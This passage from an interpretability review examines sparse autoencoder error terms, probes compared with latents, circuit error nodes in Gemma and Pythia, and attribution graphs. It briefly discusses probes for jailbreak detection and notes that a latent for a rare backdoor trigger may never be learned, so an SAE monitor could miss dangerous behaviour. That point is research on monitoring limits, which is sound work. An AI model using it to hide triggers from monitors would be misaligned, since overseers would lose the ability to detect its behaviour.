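The probe learns two vectors. The vector q determines how much weight aₜ each token t gets, and v reads the property from that token's activation xₜ. The weights add up to 1, so the probe can concentrate on a few relevant tokens or average over many.

The choice of baseline greatly changed how often SAE probes won:

| SAE probe | Dense probe | SAE win rate |
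|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

SAE probes appeared about nine times as successful when only the latents were pooled, but more than half of their wins disappeared when the dense activations were pooled too. On a hate-speech task, for example, the last-token dense probe had an AUROC of 0.722, the best pooled SAE probe had 0.788, and the attention probe, which pools the dense activations, had 0.812.

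These percentages are based on few tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 random datasets, but they list results for 46. The percentages exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

The unequal comparison in the middle row also occurs in other work. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that SAE features beat dense probes at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. However, their SAE probe used activations from every token, while their dense probe used only those from the last token. For the SAE probe, they summed each latent's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1.

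The choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two studies also differ in data, selection of latents and classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to zeros and ones in their pooled experiment, and it made the SAE probes worse.

### Where latents match or beat dense probes

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results for SAEs on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token. Its max-pooled latents beat last-token dense probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions.

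They did not test an attention probe, and max-pooling the raw activations did not help, so their result resembles the 19.6% comparison. They also added a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token after the question. This worked about as well and needed less training data. They suspect the question causes the model to move the relevant information to that token, while max-pooling collects it from where it already is.

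Sentiment was an exception, with max-pooled latents doing worse than last-token probes when there were few training examples. This is probably because the last token of a film review already carries most of the sentiment and other tokens add noise. The max-pooled latents also generalised worse than the plain dense probe in two of four tests that moved from English to other languages or from single messages to conversations.

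Tillman and Mossing noted that keeping only 64 latents per token destroys some information, so they also trained probes on the encoder's outputs before the SAE discards the smaller ones. At the last token, these probes performed almost as well as the dense probe on sentiment. But before that step, the encoder is a linear map of the activation with many more outputs than inputs, which normally preserves everything a dense probe could read, including whatever later goes into the error. The result therefore isn't evidence that the dictionary is complete.

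Goodfire, an interpretability company, found the clearest practical advantage for SAEs. It built the Japanese technology company Rakuten a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The training data had to be artificial for privacy reasons, but the detector had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. Goodfire probed layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and classified each token separately. The SAE probe lost much less accuracy than the dense probes on real messages. It also beat attention probes, so pooling doesn't explain this result.

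When a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, the SAE probe matched a smaller model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, but it did worse than that model when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe. On English-only data, however, SAE probes did not beat dense probes.

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real data may have been larger, and Japanese text may have mattered. Its SAE also had only 32,768 latents, or eight per activation dimension, while most earlier work used about 32. A smaller dictionary may split concepts less, which would make a probe trained on English or artificial text less likely to depend on an overly narrow latent.

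The type of classifier may also have favoured the latents. Goodfire used a random forest for its SAE probe and XGBoost for its main dense probe. Both are built from decision trees, which usually test one variable at a time, and this suits latents better than the coordinates of an activation. However, Goodfire had also tried logistic regression and chose the best classifier for each type of input. In a simpler setting, Bricken and colleagues also found that decision trees worked better on latents than on raw activations, though the trees did worse than logistic regression.

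Single latents can also do well. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino looked for latents in Qwen3.6-27B that show whether the model knows of a person, place or other named thing. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898), compared with 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941) for a dense probe one layer later. Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable because the intervals overlap.

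This doesn't show that the two probes are equally good. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.03 to 0.17, which is consistent with no gap and also with a gap larger than the one the DeepMind team found in reconstructions. The probes probably share test examples, which would usually narrow the interval, but a comparison on more examples would be more conclusive.

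Although the latent was a successful classifier, changing it alone had no effect on how appropriately the model refused to answer. Removing 200 latents raised the rate of wrong answers about things the model knew from 62% to 77% and lowered the rate of correct answers from 8% to 0%.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of those labels were wrong. On the sentences with wrong labels, the latent agreed with the corrected labels much more often than a dense logistic regression probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy on the whole corrected dataset, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels had been right.

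A high score doesn't guarantee that a latent represents the property in question. In three tasks on news topics, the same latent reached an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently because it responded to text length. Chance matches are also likely in a large dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that sparse probes still scored well when the researchers froze important parts of an SAE at random values.

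### A classifier trained on the error

Bricken and colleagues also tested the error term directly in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a classifier to detect prompts about biological weapons using only the error at the last token. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the full activation.

They suspected shrinkage, which would leave a weak copy of each active latent's direction in the error, as in the French example. The strong result on the error alone therefore doesn't show that the latents lacked task-relevant information.

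A more suggestive result came from cases where the latents did worse than the full activation. Giving the latent classifier the error classifier's predicted probability of harm as an extra input closed the gap. The simplest explanation is that the error held useful information that the latents had lost.

But the latents may have contained the same information in a form that was hard to learn from. This SAE had a million latents, so a classifier could easily have overfitted or given no weight to the relevant ones. The extra input was a single prediction made from a dense vector, which would have been much easier to use. Replacing it with the prediction of a classifier trained on the reconstruction would test this explanation. If that also closed the gap, the gap would come from the difficulty of learning from the latents, not from information the SAE had left out. Bricken and colleagues, who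 presented the work as preliminary, did not investigate this further.

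## Error terms in a circuit for subject-verb agreement

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find in the error. A team at AI Safety Camp tested this in 2025 by changing the error while the model chose a verb to agree with an earlier subject. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girls", so the model should prefer "go" to "goes". Removing SAE errors from Gemma 2 2B eliminated most of its preference for the correct verb, and resetting about 25 latents restored most of it.

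### Circuits with error nodes

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers draw it as a graph in which each node is something the model computes and each connection shows that one node influences another.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of SAE latents. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) outputs of every layer of Pythia-70M, then split each of these vectors into its latents and the error. The split leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but lets a researcher alter one part without the others. At each token, each latent is one node in the circuit. The whole error is also one node, although it is a vector with as many entries as the activation. The error made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

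Activation patching measures how much a node matters. It takes two prompts that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and "The girl that the assistants hate". The researcher runs the model on the plural prompt but gives one node the value it has on the singular prompt. If m is the log-probability of "goes" minus that of "go", then

effect = m(plural prompt, node value from singular prompt) − m(plural prompt)

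A positive effect means that the swapped value pushes the answer towards "goes".

Patching every node separately would take a run of the model for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient of m, the rate at which m changes as each node changes:

effect ≈ gradient · (value on singular prompt − value on plural prompt)

If a latent is 3 on the singular prompt and 1 on the plural prompt, and m rises by 0.4 per unit, the estimate is 0.8. For an error node, the gradient and the difference are both vectors, and the estimate is their dot product. Marks and colleagues found this approximation poor in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over several points between the two values. The AI Safety Camp team skipped the averaging and checked the estimates on error nodes in Gemma's residual stream, where they correlated almost perfectly with the results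 of real patching.

The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit. To test it, researchers set every node outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset, which is called mean ablation, and see how much of the model's performance survives. The faithfulness score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. If m is 5 for M, 4 for C and 1 for ∅, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

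### Removing the errors from Pythia

Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance on four kinds of agreement sentence. The count makes the circuits look simpler than they are, because an error node counts as one node but can hold as much information as the whole activation. Marks and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness with the error nodes removed.

Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that a circuit of any size could reach. The difference makes sense, since an MLP's output is only one layer's contribution, while the residual stream also carries the contributions of all earlier layers.

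However, the errors alone were not enough for the task. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance even when every error node stayed in place. Pythia needed both the latents and the residual stream's errors to choose the right verb.

### The chain of errors in Gemma

Marks and colleagues later used Gemma Scope SAEs to trace a circuit in Gemma 2 2B for the relative-clause sentences. The AI Safety Camp team started from their diagram and asked what its error nodes were doing.

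Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The most influential error nodes were at the last token, "hate", where the model predicts the next verb. In the diagram, attention brings the subject's grammatical number to this token at about layer 16, and a latent for plural subjects appears at layer 18. Before that, error nodes in successive layers had strong connections to one another but few to the latents alongside them.

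The team hypothesized that these errors held unfinished versions of the plural-subject latent. If so, removing the errors should impair the model's choice of verb, and resetting that latent alone to its normal value should restore it.

### Why the team filtered its data

The team computed faithfulness for each prompt and averaged the scores. This average is unreliable if the full model gives the two verbs nearly equal probability on some prompts, because the denominator of the faithfulness score is then close to zero.

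Suppose that on one prompt the preferences of the full model, the circuit and the ablated model are 6, 3 and 0, which gives a faithfulness of 0.5. On another they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a faithfulness of 5. The average is 2.75, although the circuit does only half as well as the model on the one prompt where the model has a clear preference. Marks and colleagues' published formula avoids most of this problem by averaging the preferences before dividing, which gives 0.57 in this example.

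The team instead kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which Gemma's preference for the correct verb exceeded 4, which makes that verb at least 55 times as likely as the wrong one. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this filter lowered average faithfulness from 0.833 to 0.526. The filtered scores also formed two clusters, because the circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

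The filter removed a distortion, but it also limits the later results to the one-third of sentences on which Gemma was most confident.

### Ablation and restoration

The main experiment mean-ablated the residual-stream errors at the last token in every layer except 24 and 25. The team left those two out because its hypothesis didn't apply to them. The model should have finished computing the subject's number by then, and swapping the error at layer 24 moved the answer in the opposite direction from swapping errors at the other layers.

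| Change to the model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Errors ablated in layers 0 to 23 | 0.13 |
| The same, with about 25 latents restored at layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Errors ablated in layers 11 to 18 only | about 0.3 |

The team restored the latents by setting them to the values they had before the ablation, which recovered 71% to 83% of the lost score. Restoring latents at layers 16 and 17 made little difference, and stopping the ablation at layer 18 instead of layer 23 hardly changed the results.

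The original hypothesis was too simple, because the single plural-subject latent was not enough to explain the damage from removing the error terms. But much of the damage occurred because a small group of latents no longer took their normal values, which made the model worse at choosing the correct verb form.

The restoration doesn't show what was in the errors. It would produce the same recovery after any damage before layer 18 that stopped these latents from working, whether the damage removed the subject's number or only disrupted the layers that compute it.

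The team located the important errors by ablating error terms in several adjacent layers at a time. Ablating them in short runs of early layers had little effect, and faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1 before layer 10. Ablating them in runs of eight layers was far more harmful, most of all in layers 11 to 18. In early and middle layers, these ablations did more harm than ablating latents in the same layers, even when attribution patching assigned those latents more total influence.

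The team was cautious about this comparison because other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablated ones. Ablating a whole error vector is also a different kind of intervention from ablating chosen latents.

Over short runs of layers, setting the errors to zero hurt more than replacing them with their average, whereas for latents the choice made little difference. Part of what the error contributes must therefore be the same across prompts. A constant vector can't indicate whether the subject is singular or plural, so this part may keep the activation in the range that later layers can handle. But when the team also restored latents, zeroing the errors worked better than averaging them, contrary to the team's expectation, and restoring the top 100 latents at layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.0.

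### Four explanations

The SAEs may have missed a feature. If the dictionaries have no latent for the subject's number, or for something the model needs to compute it, that information ends up in the error. The team considered this the obvious explanation but found it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss the same common piece of grammar.

This is less surprising given that the SAEs share a training method and the residual stream passes most of its contents from each layer to the next. A direction too weak for one SAE to learn will often be too weak for the next. This would also explain the chain, since neighbouring errors that contain the same missing direction would be strongly connected.

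The team preferred cross-layer superposition as the explanation. Superposition usually means that a model represents more concepts than one layer has dimensions. Anthropic researchers proposed a cross-layer version, in which a model also spreads the computation of a single feature over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer may then capture only a fragment of that feature.

For example, let p be the direction for plural subjects and q a perpendicular direction. Suppose layer 17 adds p + q to the residual stream and layer 18 adds p − q. A latent with a threshold of 1.5 along p would stay at zero after layer 17, so p + q would go into the error. The same latent would activate after layer 18, because adding p − q to p + q gives 2p.

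To test this, the team tried to train crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. A crosscoder might have linked the fragments to the finished feature, but too many latents never became active and the reconstructions were poor, so the idea remains untested.

A third possibility is that the error terms contain redundant older features. Training may produce several mechanisms for the same task, and a model can keep an early one after it starts using a better one. But removing a backup shouldn't reduce faithfulness to 0.13, which is evidence against this explanation.

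Finally, the errors might carry no specific information about the subject. Without them, later layers receive activations unlike those in training, and may fail for that reason alone. A reader of the study raised this possibility, citing the split between linear and nonlinear error. He suggested that if restoring the nonlinear part were enough to repair the circuit, the error might matter only because it keeps activations similar to those in training.

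One of the researchers replied by pointing to the patching results. When the team patched in the error from the prompt with the other subject, Gemma's answer shifted towards that prompt's verb. If the error only made activations look natural, patching should have had no such effect, because the errors from both prompts are equally natural. The reader agreed that this made his explanation much weaker, but thought the explanation might still account for part of the damage.

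The reply is convincing on a narrow point. The errors contain information about the subject's number, and the model responds to it.

But the swap doesn't show that the dictionaries lack the subject's number, because shrinkage could have the same effect. Refitting the active latents before swapping would test for this.

The swap also doesn't show how much of the fall to 0.13 came from losing that information. One way to find out would be to replace each error with one from an unrelated prompt whose subject has the same grammatical number, and then with one from a prompt whose subject has the other number. If the same-number errors preserved the model's performance and the others destroyed it, performance would depend on the information about number. If both destroyed it, performance would depend on something else in the error.

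### When latents change, so does the error

The restoration experiment also leaves the error at a value that no longer fits, as most edits of SAE latents do. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, encountered this problem with agreement sentences in Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs at layers 3 and 4 with 16 active latents per token. Setting one latent to zero at layer 3 changed which latents were active at layer 4 in 84% of cases.

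Standard circuit methods don't account for these switches. Li developed a method that predicts them. Its median error for the change in the layer-4 latents was 0.121, compared with 0.739 for the standard method (an error of 1 is no better than predicting no change). But when Li wrote the predicted latents back into the model, the new method gave a worse estimate than the standard one of how the model's preference between verbs would change.

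The reason is that latents switching on and off changed the reconstruction more than the activation changed. Since x = x̂ + e, the error must have moved the other way to make up the difference. An experiment that updates the latents but keeps the old error therefore creates an activation that the model would not have produced. In a circuit, an error node's value depends partly on which latents the encoder selects, so the node is not a cause independent of the latents.

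### Do SAEs miss how features combine?

Agreement across a relative clause requires the model to combine the facts that the subject is plural and that the clause about the assistants has ended. Perhaps SAEs capture the separate concepts but leave their combinations in the error.

Another part of the AI Safety Camp project used probes to look for such combinations. Its test sentences had the form "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", with either Bob or Alice as the speaker. One probe had to detect whether either Alice was speaking or the statement was correct, but not both. Neither fact alone gives the answer. Probes for such combinations were more accurate on the error than on the reconstruction, but their accuracy on the reconstruction was also very high, so the SAE had not lost the combinations.

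The probes on the error even beat those on the full activation for some simple properties, but this was because of how the probes were trained. When the researcher switched from a general-purpose optimiser with default settings to ordinary logistic regression and tried a range of other tasks, accuracy rose everywhere and the probes on the full activation did better. He advised scepticism about all the results from the earlier probes, including those on combinations.

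*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) generalizes the same idea into a theory that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they interact. For example, "surprise" means something different beside "birthday" than beside "diagnosis", and a sum of separate latents can't express that difference.

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The prediction had a linear part (a weighted sum of the latents) and a nonlinear part (built from products of pairs of latents). Adding the prediction to the SAE's reconstruction cut the error by 23.4%.

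If missing combinations caused most of the error, the products should have done most of the work. Instead, the linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction. A weighted sum of latents can be absorbed into the dictionary by changing the direction of each latent, whose value is fᵢ, from dᵢ to dᵢ + wᵢ:

Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

Most of the improvement was therefore of a kind that a better ordinary SAE could have achieved. The baseline was also weaker than necessary, because it kept only the 250 strongest latents, although Claflin had trained the SAE with 1,024 active at a time.

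Training the SAE and the second network together worked better, lowering the reconstruction error by 41.3%, from 0.275 to 0.162. The damage to the model's predictions fell by 51.9% with both parts of the correction and by 50.9% with the linear part alone, so the products added only one percentage point. Claflin also found one unit in the nonlinear part that affected formal and emotional words in a way that neither property explained separately. The p-value was 0.027, which is weak evidence at best for a unit picked from 7,500. These experiments indicate that combinations of two latents account for little of the error, though SAEs may well miss some combinations.

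### Error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit research has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its next token on a particular prompt. Instead of SAEs, they used transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, so the latents describe what the MLP does. In their cross-layer transcoders, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One latent can therefore represent a feature that the model builds up over several layers.

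The error here is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. In a small research model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents and a normalised error of about 11.5%. When its predictions replaced all the MLP outputs, the model still produced the same next token on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the errors back as constants, so that the output matches the original model's exactly.

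An error node in such a graph influences later nodes but has no incoming connections. The researchers write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere". A chain of causes therefore can't be traced back past an error node.

To calculate how much passes through error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues let A be a table that gives the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring signs. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths of two steps, and so on, so the total influence is

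B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They summarise the result in two scores, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines concisely. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without ending at an error node.

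Replacement falls much faster than completeness because each step is another point where a path can end at an error. If each node receives 80% of its input from latents or prompt tokens, completeness is 0.80, but only 64% (0.8²) of the influence is still traceable after two steps, and 41% after four.

The researchers' figures for one example prompt show the pattern:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Influence that starts in error nodes |
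|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The last column is 1 minus the replacement score. It may overstate the role of reconstruction errors, because the researchers prune minor nodes from these graphs and count pruned nodes as errors.

Most of the gain from the cross-layer design in this example seems to come from shorter paths. Completeness barely differs, so individual nodes get about the same share of their input from errors in both designs. On another prompt, which asked for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a path of seven successive latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into the first layer, and its average path was 2.3 steps long instead of 3.7.

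Influence in the graph is only an estimate of causal effect. When the researchers ablated latents in the original model, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. This agreement is good, but the test did not cover error nodes.

Error nodes obstruct analysis most on unusual prompts. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing code, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They could see latents related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but they could not trace what had activated them because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A transcoder trained on ordinary text presumably reconstructs such a prompt badly.

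### Improvements in 2026

Later transcoders have scored higher. Those trained with *CLT-Forge* (2026), a free software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reached a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. By the same calculation as before, errors account for about a fifth of the influence. These are small models, and the prompts differ from Anthropic's, so the figures don't measure progress since 2025. *Cross-Layer TopK* makes a fairer comparison by testing four designs on the same 100 prompts. Its own design, which lets the number of active latents vary between layers, scored highest on both measures.

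Another approach avoids error nodes by using the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Marks and colleagues' agreement sentences to study Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, whereas in Pythia it had taken about 1,500 to explain half of the model's performance.

Much of the improvement came from the choice of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the values inside each MLP, before its last linear map mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP's outputs. They also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately. Their circuits cover only the MLPs, and the attention modules run as usual. Still, a few hundred nodes with no error term can describe the MLPs' part in this task, which weakens the case that agreement depends on something inherently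 hard to break into parts.

A high replacement score doesn't guarantee an understandable circuit, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph with every MLP neuron in it has a score of 1.0 because nothing is left out. Such a graph would have no error nodes, but it might be hard to read. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated latents in Pythia as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

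## Which information the training objective leaves in the error

A well-trained SAE can still leave recognisable concepts in its error, because its loss measures only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives from the loss alone which patterns can remain in the error after training.

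### A condition on the finished dictionary

Dorrell uses the standard loss but writes the penalty as 2λ‖f‖₁, so each active latent undershoots by λ. The analysis ignores the encoder and lets each latent take the non-negative value that minimizes the loss. Real encoders do not find these values exactly, and their mistakes add to the error.

Let d be the direction of one latent, with length 1. At an optimum, the error e satisfies

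d·e = λ on tokens where the latent is active

d·e ≤ λ on tokens where it is off

If the error on some token had a component along d larger than λ, raising the latent would reduce the squared error by more than it increased the penalty.

Now suppose the dictionary lacks a concept with direction u. Let s be the concept's strength on each token minus its average strength, and let σ² be the variance of s. If s is uncorrelated with the rest of the error, the concept can stay there only if, for every latent,

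λ · min(s) ≤ −σ²(d·u) ≤ λ · max(s)

where the minimum and maximum cover only the tokens on which that latent is off.

The latent could absorb part of the concept if its values changed by a small multiple of s. But its values can't be negative, so if the change would push them below zero on tokens where the latent is off, all of them have to rise by a constant, which increases the penalty. When s varies widely on those tokens, adding and subtracting it both increase the penalty, so the concept stays in the error. A larger λ widens the permitted range, so an SAE trained to be sparser can leave more information in the error.

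For example, suppose λ = 1 and consider a latent for French. The dictionary has no direction for legal language, which has strength 4 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its average strength is 0.4, so s is 3.6 on legal tokens and −0.4 on the others, and σ² is 1.44. The first two rows below use these numbers. In the third row, legal language also has strength 1 on another 10% of tokens, all English.

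| Where legal language occurs | s while the French latent is off | Cosines between d and u that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| French and English | −0.4 to 3.6 | Anything up to 0.28 |
| French only | Always −0.4 | Only 0.28 |
| Strongly in French, weakly in English | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.34 to 0.34 |

Legal language can stay in the error if it occurs in both languages and its direction is perpendicular to the French one. If it occurs only in French, a perpendicular direction violates the condition. Dorrell illustrates this case with a dictionary that has a latent for dogs but none for labradors. Training mixes the labrador direction into the dog latent, but one latent can't exactly reconstruct both labradors and other dogs, so part of the difference between them remains in the error.

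The concepts that an SAE can most easily leave out are therefore those that vary independently of the ones it has learned.

### Why rare concepts are at risk

The condition above covers changes to existing latents. Dorrell also shows that a spare latent would help whenever the error on some token is longer than λ. With enough latents, an optimal SAE would have no error longer than λ, but it might need a separate latent for almost every activation. Real SAEs have a fixed number of latents, so using one for a concept leaves fewer for other concepts.

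A short calculation shows how rare concepts fare. Suppose a concept has strength h on a fraction q of tokens and is perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary. Without a latent, it contributes h² to the loss on each of those tokens. With one, the latent's value is h − λ, so the contribution is λ² for the remaining error plus 2λ(h − λ) for the penalty. The average saving is

q(h − λ)²

With λ = 1 and h = 4, a concept on 1% of tokens saves 0.09. A concept of the same strength on one token in a million saves 0.000009. The rare concept would need a strength of 301 to save as much as the common one.

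This calculation does not depend on what the concept means. If a model behaves dangerously only after a rare trigger, a latent for the trigger may reduce the loss less than another latent for punctuation. A behaviour that the model learned after the SAE was trained has q = 0, so a latent for it would not have reduced the loss. Wider SAEs have room for rarer concepts, although the measured error seems to level off above zero as they widen.

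### Testing the condition on real SAEs

Dorrell tested public SAEs for GPT-2 small that others had trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the penalty. The main SAE, at layer 8, has 24,576 latents. Its training settings imply a typical λ of 2.32, and the median error along the directions of active latents was 2.38, close to the predicted undershoot.

The test of missing patterns used the 50 directions along which the error varied most. For each pair of latent and direction, Dorrell calculated the smallest λ that would satisfy the condition, then divided the largest of these values by the λ used in training, with a ratio above 1 counting as a violation.

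| Text | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Web pages; English, German and French Wikipedia | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| The Pile, a mixed collection that includes code | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| Program code | 1.0 to 1.9 |

The main SAE narrowly failed on code, where four latents exceeded the limit by 1% to 5%. A much smaller SAE with 768 latents failed clearly, with 18 latents over the limit. All the violating latents overlapped with the largest direction in the error, which runs from indentation spaces to fragments of variable names. On web pages, most of these latents respond to formatting or unusual characters, such as rows of equals signs and pieces of curly quotation marks. The error on code therefore contained whitespace patterns that existing latents could have absorbed if the SAE had trained on more code.

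An SAE can pass the test and still miss most of the activation, because the condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. German and French produced larger errors than English without violating the condition. When Dorrell applied the layer 8 SAE to activations from layer 4, its FVU rose from 0.14 to 0.77, but the ratio was still only 0.78.

A related condition is that, in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs on web pages, but did find some in French, German and code. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it was active so often that a latent for words like "as" was never active without it. In Python code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches on web pages was active inside nested indentation. A latent's usual description can therefore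 be wrong on unfamiliar text, even when the latents contain the information.

### Typos and fine-tuned models

Typos are a milder kind of unfamiliar input. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories with no typos, then trained SAEs on its activations. They processed text one character at a time so that a typo wouldn't also change how the words split into tokens.

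When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more latents became active over the course of a passage. The researchers report that the reconstruction error also rose. They combine this error with the activity of unusual latents in one score, which rose on average from 527.9 to 568.7 (about 8%) when half the words had typos. It is unclear how much of this increase came from the error.

These SAEs could respond to strange text by activating more latents. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number, so it would presumably leave more of the activation in its error. But a larger error needn't contain a concept that the latents miss, since the model itself may process such text poorly. For example, typos in 5% of the words in a benchmark's questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%.

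Prasanth looked for new directions in versions of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change while the original weights stay fixed. When Prasanth passed the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations through Gemma Scope SAEs, the errors were longer than the differences at all six layers and for all four adapter sizes, so a reconstruction of zero would have been more accurate. SAEs trained on the differences had errors 34% to 65% as long as the differences.

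This comparison probably exaggerates how much the original SAEs would miss in practice. An SAE adds a fixed offset to every reconstruction, and its thresholds suit whole activations, so reconstructing a difference does not give the same result as subtracting one reconstruction from another. A fairer test would reconstruct both models' activations separately and measure how much of their difference the reconstructions preserve.

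Prasanth also compared the two dictionaries and found that latents trained on an adapter had an average cosine of 0.071 with the closest of the 16,384 Gemma Scope directions. The closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.067. The paper instead uses a baseline near 0, which is the average for a single pair of random directions.

The adapter latents were thus barely closer to the old dictionary than chance. The adapters may have written in new directions, or many of the new latents may have stayed near their random starting points because training used only about a million tokens. Prasanth used one random seed and did not compare two SAEs trained on the original model. The adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so the experiment did not test whether an SAE would miss new behaviour.

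For newly trained behaviour, the calculation of how much a latent reduces the training loss is stronger evidence than the adapter experiment. Training the SAE further on the new model can help, as fine-tuning on chat data did for harmful intent, but only if the behaviour occurs often enough in the data for the SAE to learn a latent for it.

### Curved and many-dimensional concepts

Frequent concepts can also end up partly in the error if they don't fit along a single direction. Suppose a model arranges the months in a circle, and an SAE has twelve latents pointing 30° apart. A date halfway between two months is 15° from the nearest direction. If only one latent is active, at least sin 15°, or 26%, of the activation's length stays in the error. This error points towards the other month, so it contains information about the date. If both neighbouring latents are active, the SAE can reconstruct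 the activation exactly.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied how they represent concepts that vary continuously, including years, temperatures and colours. In principle, an SAE could represent a curve with a small fixed group of latents, as many as the dimensions of the flat space that contains it. In all five designs, the latents instead each covered a stretch of the curve and overlapped with one another, so the SAEs needed many more latents than dimensions. For years, some latents followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

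The reconstructions preserved most of the curve's shape, though the researchers analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The main problem is that a single latent captures only a fragment of the concept, so someone who inspects latents one at a time could miss the curve even if little of it is in the error.

Concepts with many dimensions can lose more of their variance to the error. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) created artificial data with five concepts that had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k, the number of active latents, exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. With k = 64, more than a fifth of the variance of the 126-dimensional concept stayed in the error. SAEs with ReLU or JumpReLU did better because they could activate more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

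Those designs had a different weakness, because each of their latents responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a two-dimensional test, no single latent had an F1 above 0.5 on a cluster that such a boundary couldn't separate from the others, while some scored 1.0 on a cluster that it could. A combination of latents might still have identified the first cluster.

The artificial concepts varied equally in all their dimensions, which real concepts may not do. But in small transformers trained on an artificial language, different parts of speech also needed different values of k. A sparse autoencoder with a fixed k therefore probably represents some real concepts worse than others.

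### Lost variance without lost information

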